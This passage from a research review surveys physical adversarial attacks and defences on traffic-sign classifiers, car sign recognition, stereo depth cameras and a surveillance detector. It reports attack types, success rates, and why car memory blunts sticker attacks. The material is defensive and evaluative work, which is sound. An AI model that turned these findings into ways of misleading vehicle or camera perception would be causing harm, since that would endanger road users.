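| Random shadows in training | 15.9% | 28.4% | 55.3% |
| Adaptive threshold map | 73.8% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| Edge map | 75.4% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered signs fell by only about one point, to 98%. The attacker's search could query the defended network directly, so the attack was not transferred from another model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the maps hide the network's gradient, but the shadow search never uses the gradient. The defence combines maps, shadows and altered copies, so these figures don't show how much the maps contribute alone.

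Wang and colleagues also say that the edge map forces the attacker to make more tries, with 456 per success at k = 0.43 against 126 for shadow training. The 126 appears to be a mix-up, because Zhong and colleagues reported 127 tries for the network with no defence and 465 for the one trained on shadows. The edge map is therefore probably no better than shadow training on this measure.

The tests used only digital shadows, and the attack still worked on more than a fifth of the signs when the shadows were of average darkness. Wang and colleagues call this robustness too low for a critical task like reading signs. The defence might not help much against a leaf, because the argument about k depends on the pattern under the shadow staying visible.

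### Checking old photographs of the same sign

An attacker who shades a sign today can't change what it looked like last year. Etim and Szefer (2024) base a defence on this in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*. A car looks up its location in Google Street View, fetches three earlier pictures of the sign in front of it, classifies them along with its current picture, and uses the most common label.

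A test of the idea used five US signs with digital shadows that made LISA-CNN misread every one. The network read all 15 of the earlier pictures correctly, with 68% to 95% confidence, so the vote gave the right answer for all five signs. A network trained on shadows got only two of the five right.

This "100% effectiveness" was measured on five signs, and it follows from the voting rule. If the three old pictures agree, the camera's current view can't affect the result. The vote would work equally well against leaves, stickers or a laser, and knowing about the defence wouldn't help someone who could only alter the sign. Such an attacker would have to falsify the car's location or the stored pictures, which Etim and Szefer assume is impossible. But if a road crew changes a limit from 80 to 30, the vote will still return 80, which is the kind of error that Tramèr and colleagues warned about.

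Etim and Szefer suggest that the car could give a warning when old and new pictures of a sign give different results. That seems a better use of the pictures than a vote, though the car would still have to choose a speed. New signs have no old pictures, some countries have no Street View, and the pictures that programs can download are often too coarse to read. The extra computation is small if the car fetches and classifies the old pictures before it sets off.

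### Training with descriptions in words

LAMDA, a method from MohajerAnsari and colleagues, uses written descriptions to teach a sign classifier what matters about each sign. It needs neither altered pictures nor a map of the area. NVILA, a vision-language model, first describes the training pictures in phrases such as "White sign, red border, number 50". OpenCLIP's text encoder then turns the descriptions and sign names into embeddings, which stay fixed during training.

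The classifier learns from three losses added together:

L + λ·L_description + μ·L_name.

L is the usual loss for the correct label. L_description has the same form as CLIP's training loss. A small extra network converts the classifier's internal features into an embedding, and the loss compares this embedding with the fixed description of every kind of sign. L_name gives partial credit for signs with similar names, so confusing two speed limits counts as a smaller mistake than confusing a speed limit with "no entry". After training, the developer discards the extra network and all the text, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

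MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four networks on German and US signs against three attacks: the triangular shadow, a natural-light attack, and printed patches computed with the stop-sign method. The table shows accuracy before and after adding LAMDA.

| Signs | Network | Shadow | Light | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | ResNet-18 | 61.4% → 73.9% | 75.8% → 79.4% | 50.4% → 54.8% |
| German | ResNet-34 | 56.7% → 65.9% | 73.8% → 76.1% | 55.3% → 60.4% |
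| German | Swin-T | 71.1% → 74.4% | 75.6% → 76.6% | 66.9% → 69.1% |
| German | ViT-B/16 | 68.1% → 76.3% | 71.1% → 75.4% | 58.9% → 60.8% |
| US | ResNet-18 | 61.6% → 66.3% | 48.4% → 50.9% | 51.5% → 55.1% |
| US | ResNet-34 | 58.4% → 64.8% | 42.3% → 55.5% | 56.8% → 64.6% |
| US | Swin-T | 60.5% → 65.1% | 40.8% → 52.1% | 53.0% → 55.1% |
| US | ViT-B/16 | 60.2% → 70.3% | 43.3% → 44.7% | 43.6% → 46.5% |

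LAMDA raised accuracy on attacked signs in all 24 cases, even though it never trains on attacked pictures. Accuracy on unaltered signs rose in seven of eight cases and fell by 0.2 points in the other. But in most cases the networks still misclassified between a quarter and a half of the attacked signs. The largest gain, 13.2 points, brought accuracy only to 55.5%.

The comparison included nine other defences. Three change the training by using softened labels, blurred or noisy pictures, or dropout, which switches off random neurons. Four clean up each picture with a fixed filter, such as JPEG compression or reducing the number of colour levels. Of the other two, one randomly resizes the picture and the other averages over noisy copies, as in randomised smoothing. All nine lowered accuracy in at least one case. Averaging over noisy copies cut ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered US signs by 72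 points.

LAMDA raised accuracy the most in 19 of the 24 cases, but simple filters beat it in some of the others. On German signs with patches, reducing the colour levels raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 9.0 points, while LAMDA raised it by 1.9. JPEG compression also did better than LAMDA on the same patches with ResNet-18.

The wording seems to matter. When unrelated text replaced the descriptions and names, ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed German signs fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. But the method is sensitive to its settings. Both weights, λ and μ, were 1 in these tests, and doubling them made ResNet-18 less accurate than ordinary training did, both on unaltered German signs and under the light attack.

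The attacks were also weaker than they could have been. MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed every altered picture to mislead LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN and then showed it to the other networks, so they never searched for a shadow that would mislead a LAMDA network in particular. They leave attacks with direct access to the network for later work. Wang and colleagues gave their edge map a harder test by letting the attacker query the defended network, and it still stopped 78% of average shadows. LAMDA's German networks scored 66% to 76% in the easier test.

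The comparison also leaves out adversarial training, because the rules allowed only unaltered training pictures. This excludes two of LAMDA's most obvious competitors, the random shadows of Zhong and colleagues and the occlusion training of Wu and colleagues.

In the one physical test, the team stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances between 76 cm and 4.6 metres. Each of the four networks classified all four photographs. They got 6 of the 16 classifications right with ordinary training and 12 with LAMDA. The test used only one sign with one patch, and a moving car needs to recognise a speed limit from much farther away than 4.6 metres.

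## Tests on cars and other deployed systems

A research classifier labels one picture at a time, but a production car can read a sign many times while driving past it and shows the driver only a final result. An error on a single picture may therefore never reach the driver, or it may stay on the display long after the camera system has stopped misreading the sign.

### Published stickers on four new cars

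Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four cars past stop signs and 25 mph signs carrying stickers from earlier research. The four come from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the manufacturers, the team doesn't reveal which four and calls them C1 to C4.

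The stickers were meant to hide the sign, so that the car would display nothing. They came from three published attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests: RP₂, in the version of the stop-sign method that Eykholt's group adapted for object detectors; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019); and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The cars' software is secret, so the team computed each attack against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. The team tried each of the resulting six stickers per kind of sign three times.

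| Car and sign | Stickers that hid the sign |
|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the right sign every time. In the other two, both on C2, the sticker hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to unfamiliar models. One of the two successful stickers used RP₂, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. An attacker needs only one sticker that works, so someone who could try all six would have reliably fooled one of the five functions. The team reported the problem to C2's manufacturer and doesn't know why that function was so weak.

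The 6.67% and the 51.6% measure different things, because the original papers mostly counted single video frames on research models, while the car tests counted whole drives past a sign. The stickers in the car tests may also have been weaker than the originals. None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks with the inventors' advice. The rebuilt FTE nearly matched the original on the detector used to compute it (98.7% against 98.8%). But on six other research detectors it worked in only 35.7% of frames, compared with the 89.8% its inventors had reported for other detectors.

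The team also ran each sticker only three times, so a sticker that worked half the time would still have a one in eight chance of failing every run. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but this assumes that one model represents every car its brand sells. Even within a single car, C2, two functions gave different results.

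All of these stickers were printed patterns, so the tests give little direct evidence about leaves or shadows. A computed sticker works only if the car's software shares a weakness with the detector that the attacker used. A leaf over the symbol on a warning sign hides information that any camera needs, so it might mislead more cars, but a better network might still recognize the sign from what remains visible. The closest test of an ordinary material on production cars is still McAfee's, in which a strip of black tape misled two 2016 Teslas. The filmed shadow on a 25 mph sign misled only a small research network.

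### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so few stickers worked, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign and left the sign visible for one or three seconds. They then hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after a minute, but C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, usually keeps it for at most three seconds after it disappears from view.

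The team calls this spatial memorisation, because the car keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. This design suits the task because a new speed limit starts at the sign. All three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only as they passed the sign.

A sticker can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment of the approach, because the car stores the sign after one correct reading. An attacker who wants the car to display a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once.

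Suppose that the car gets 20 independent chances to read a sign. A sticker that hides the sign with a probability of 90% each time succeeds overall with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

A false sign that the car detects with a probability of only 10% each time succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The team's own measure works in the same way but takes account of distance and speed. It divides the approach into n stretches of road and measures fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The estimated success rates for a whole drive past the sign are

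hiding: Πᵢ fᵢ^(m/n), appearing: 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n), with m = D/(v·t).

D is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. So m is the number of chances the car gets to memorise the sign. If f is the same everywhere, the two rates become fᵐ and 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. In the example above, m = 20.

For normal driving, Wang and colleagues use an m of 2 to 5, because a sign stays in view for at least two to five seconds and can be memorised in one. With m at 5, the sticker in the example would succeed 59% of the time and the false sign 41%, so hiding would be easier. Their proof that the appearing attack does at least as well over the whole drive covers only cases where both attacks work in the same share of frames, f. The gap is widest when f is 50%. With m at 5, hiding then succeeds 3% of the time and appearing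 97%.

The result of this formula depends heavily on speed. The team drove on the roof of a car park at 5 mph, the limit there, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed the approach takes 22 seconds, which gives about 22 chances if t is one second. At 30 mph it takes under four seconds. A sticker that works 90% of the time at each chance would succeed in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The rooftop test may therefore have made the stickers look weaker than they would be on a road.

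The formula also treats the chances at different moments as independent, which they aren't. A sticker that misleads the camera at 20 metres will probably still do so at 19. If the results are positively correlated, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts and making one appear is harder. The car tests fit this, since every sticker worked in either all three runs or none.

The team also applied the measure to printed stop signs outdoors, using research detectors instead of cars. The attacker had full access to each detector. The last column averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and values of t up to one second.

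| Hiding attack | Frames in which it worked | Estimated success for a whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ worked almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that remembers earlier detections would nearly always have recognised the sign by the time it arrived. SIB has one version that hides a stop sign and another that makes a false one appear. The hiding version was about three times as successful per frame, but over a whole approach it succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version.

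Memory can't be the whole reason the cars resisted the stickers. None of the six stickers hid the stop sign from C1, which had no such memory, while two stickers worked against C2, which did have it. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor", and the results don't support a stronger claim.

Most of the natural changes tested on signs make a classifier mistake one sign for another, but the team did not test this kind of error on the cars. With such an error, the effect of the car's memory would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, a shadow on a speed limit sign matters only if it still causes the error at close range, where the digits look largest. Otherwise, one wrong reading from far away could determine what the car shows the driver.

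### Speed signs on a test track

An earlier test had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a maker of car electronics, computed patterns meant to make a car read one speed limit as another. They restricted the patterns to shades of grey, which they thought people might mistake for wear or sun damage, though they did not test this. Like the generated rust described earlier, these printed patterns imitate a natural change.

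The team expected fewer than 5% of its designs to transfer to the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So it first displayed about 1,500 designs on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45°. A classifier that had not been used to create the designs then labelled the photographs. For about 100 designs, it was wrong in more than 90% of the views in which it had classified the unaltered sign correctly. The team picked some of these designs by hand and printed them.

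A production car then drove laps of a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, while the team recorded the recognised signs from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. The team had no access to the car's software. Some signs unexpectedly made the recognition system freeze for about a minute.

The 40% applies only to designs that had already passed a demanding selection, and to one unnamed car from 2019 or earlier. It also can't be compared with the 6.67%, because the two studies define success in opposite ways. Morgulis and colleagues counted a wrong speed limit or a freeze as a success and no reaction as a failure, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted the sticker to cause no reaction. The 2019 test is more relevant to shadows and tape, which also change what a sign appears to show.

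### Stripes and distance

Some cars, drones and robots use stereo cameras, which are pairs of cameras a short distance apart, to measure how far away things are. A nearby object appears further to one side in one picture than in the other, while a distant object hardly moves. If the object shifts by s pixels between the two pictures, its distance is

Z = F·B/s,

where F is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. To find s, a program takes a small piece of one picture, slides it across the other and keeps the position with the best match.

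A repeating pattern has several good matches. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the problem in terms of a matching cost C, which is low when the two pieces look alike. If the pattern repeats every p pixels, then

C(x, s) ≈ C(x, s + k·p)

for every whole number k. Suppose that F is 700 pixels, B is 12 cm and a striped board is 7 metres away. The true shift is 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match about as well, and they correspond to distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres.

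Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this weakness to control the distance a system measures to a real obstacle. They used simple repeating patterns and did not need to optimise them against a model. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo cameras with a laser scanner, and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

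The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that projects a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, so that part of it seems closer than it is. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving software framework. The researchers used a real vehicle at the university's test site, and simulated driving at up to 40 km/h. The ZED2 they measured is a product on sale, but the braking test does not show that a car on sale would brake.

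Repeating patterns don't always mislead distance estimates. In *DepthVanish*, a plain repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. A patch covers only part of the view, so the network may have estimated the distance from the patch's surroundings. However, Bhupathiraju's team also found small patterns that worked. The spacing of the pattern and the system under test probably both matter.

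These systems return distances instead of labels, so they are not image classifiers. But the finding is relevant to natural changes because stripes are common. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says that such errors "can also happen naturally", and the University of Florida gives the example of a fence. The university does not say how often real fences cause them.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences failed against the patterns. Their defence recognises a repeating pattern from the scores of the possible matches, then stops the program from choosing a wrong distance. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi prefers this to training on more striped pictures, because it deals with the cause of the error.

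### A patterned Toyota at DEF CON

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen tried to make a surveillance system overlook a car. He worked with Donut Media, a car channel, to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drive it past a camera made by Flock, a company that sells licence plate readers. The demonstration was at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The camera recorded the Yaris, but its software reportedly did not classify it as a car.

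Swearingen himself reported the result, saying "We proved it was effective". TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) also reports his claim that the earlier work involved about 31 million tests over a year and produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Anyone can download these detectors, and he says some are used in commercial surveillance products. Defeating them does not show how often a finished product would fail.

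Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* notes that the wrapped Toyota was tested only once and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. A success rate can't be calculated from one drive past one camera, and nobody can tell how much the pattern contributed without repeated drives in the same car unwrapped. The demonstration is weaker evidence than the tests on C1 to C4, which included unaltered signs for comparison.

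The wrap is also a printed pattern that is obvious to other drivers. Carscoops contrasts it with a clear number-plate sticker shown by the journalist Benn Jordan. People could read the plate through the sticker, but it interfered with plate-reading software.

### Why not remove the sign?

Gilmer and colleagues object that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign has much easier options than computing a pattern. Anyone can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These methods take no knowledge of machine learning and work from every angle and in any light. Nicholas Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, jokingly made the same point in a 2019 talk, saying "you could just take the stop sign down", according to Synced's *Google Brain’s Nicholas Frosst on Adversarial Examples and Emotional Responses* (2019).

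The car tests strengthen this objection for attacks meant to hide a sign. The stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations, and if a car keeps detected signs in memory, detecting the sign once is enough to defeat the attack. Laying the sign face down, by contrast, hides it every time.

Altering a sign may attract less attention than removing it. Human drivers depend on signs too, so someone is likely to report a missing one, whereas a sign that people can still read may stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can go undetected for longer. Natural changes benefit most from this, as Etim and Szefer argue in the case of leaves. They are also less reliable, though, and the attacker has to find out whether the change works on the cars that use the road.

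The objection also matters less when the attacker wants to get past a camera, as in the DEF CON test, because there is no sign to remove. But the attacker may still have a simpler method. Gilmer and colleagues would expect a good prosthetic mask to be more useful than patterned glasses for passing as another person at a checkpoint, because the mask would also fool the guard.

A stronger reply is that natural changes happen without any attacker. A tree can cast the shadow, so the argument that an attacker would use a crowbar instead doesn't apply. Gilmer's group accepts this. It objects to defences against tiny computed noise, and it recommends more work on natural changes. It points out that signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers of self-driving cars have to make these cases safe whether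 or not anyone attacks.

A car that checks for crossing traffic at an unmarked junction can also cope with a hidden stop sign. That check won't help if the car reads a speed limit of 35 as 85, or brakes because a striped surface seems too close. For those errors it needs other checks, such as comparing the speed limit it read with the type of road, or its distance estimate with a second kind of sensor.
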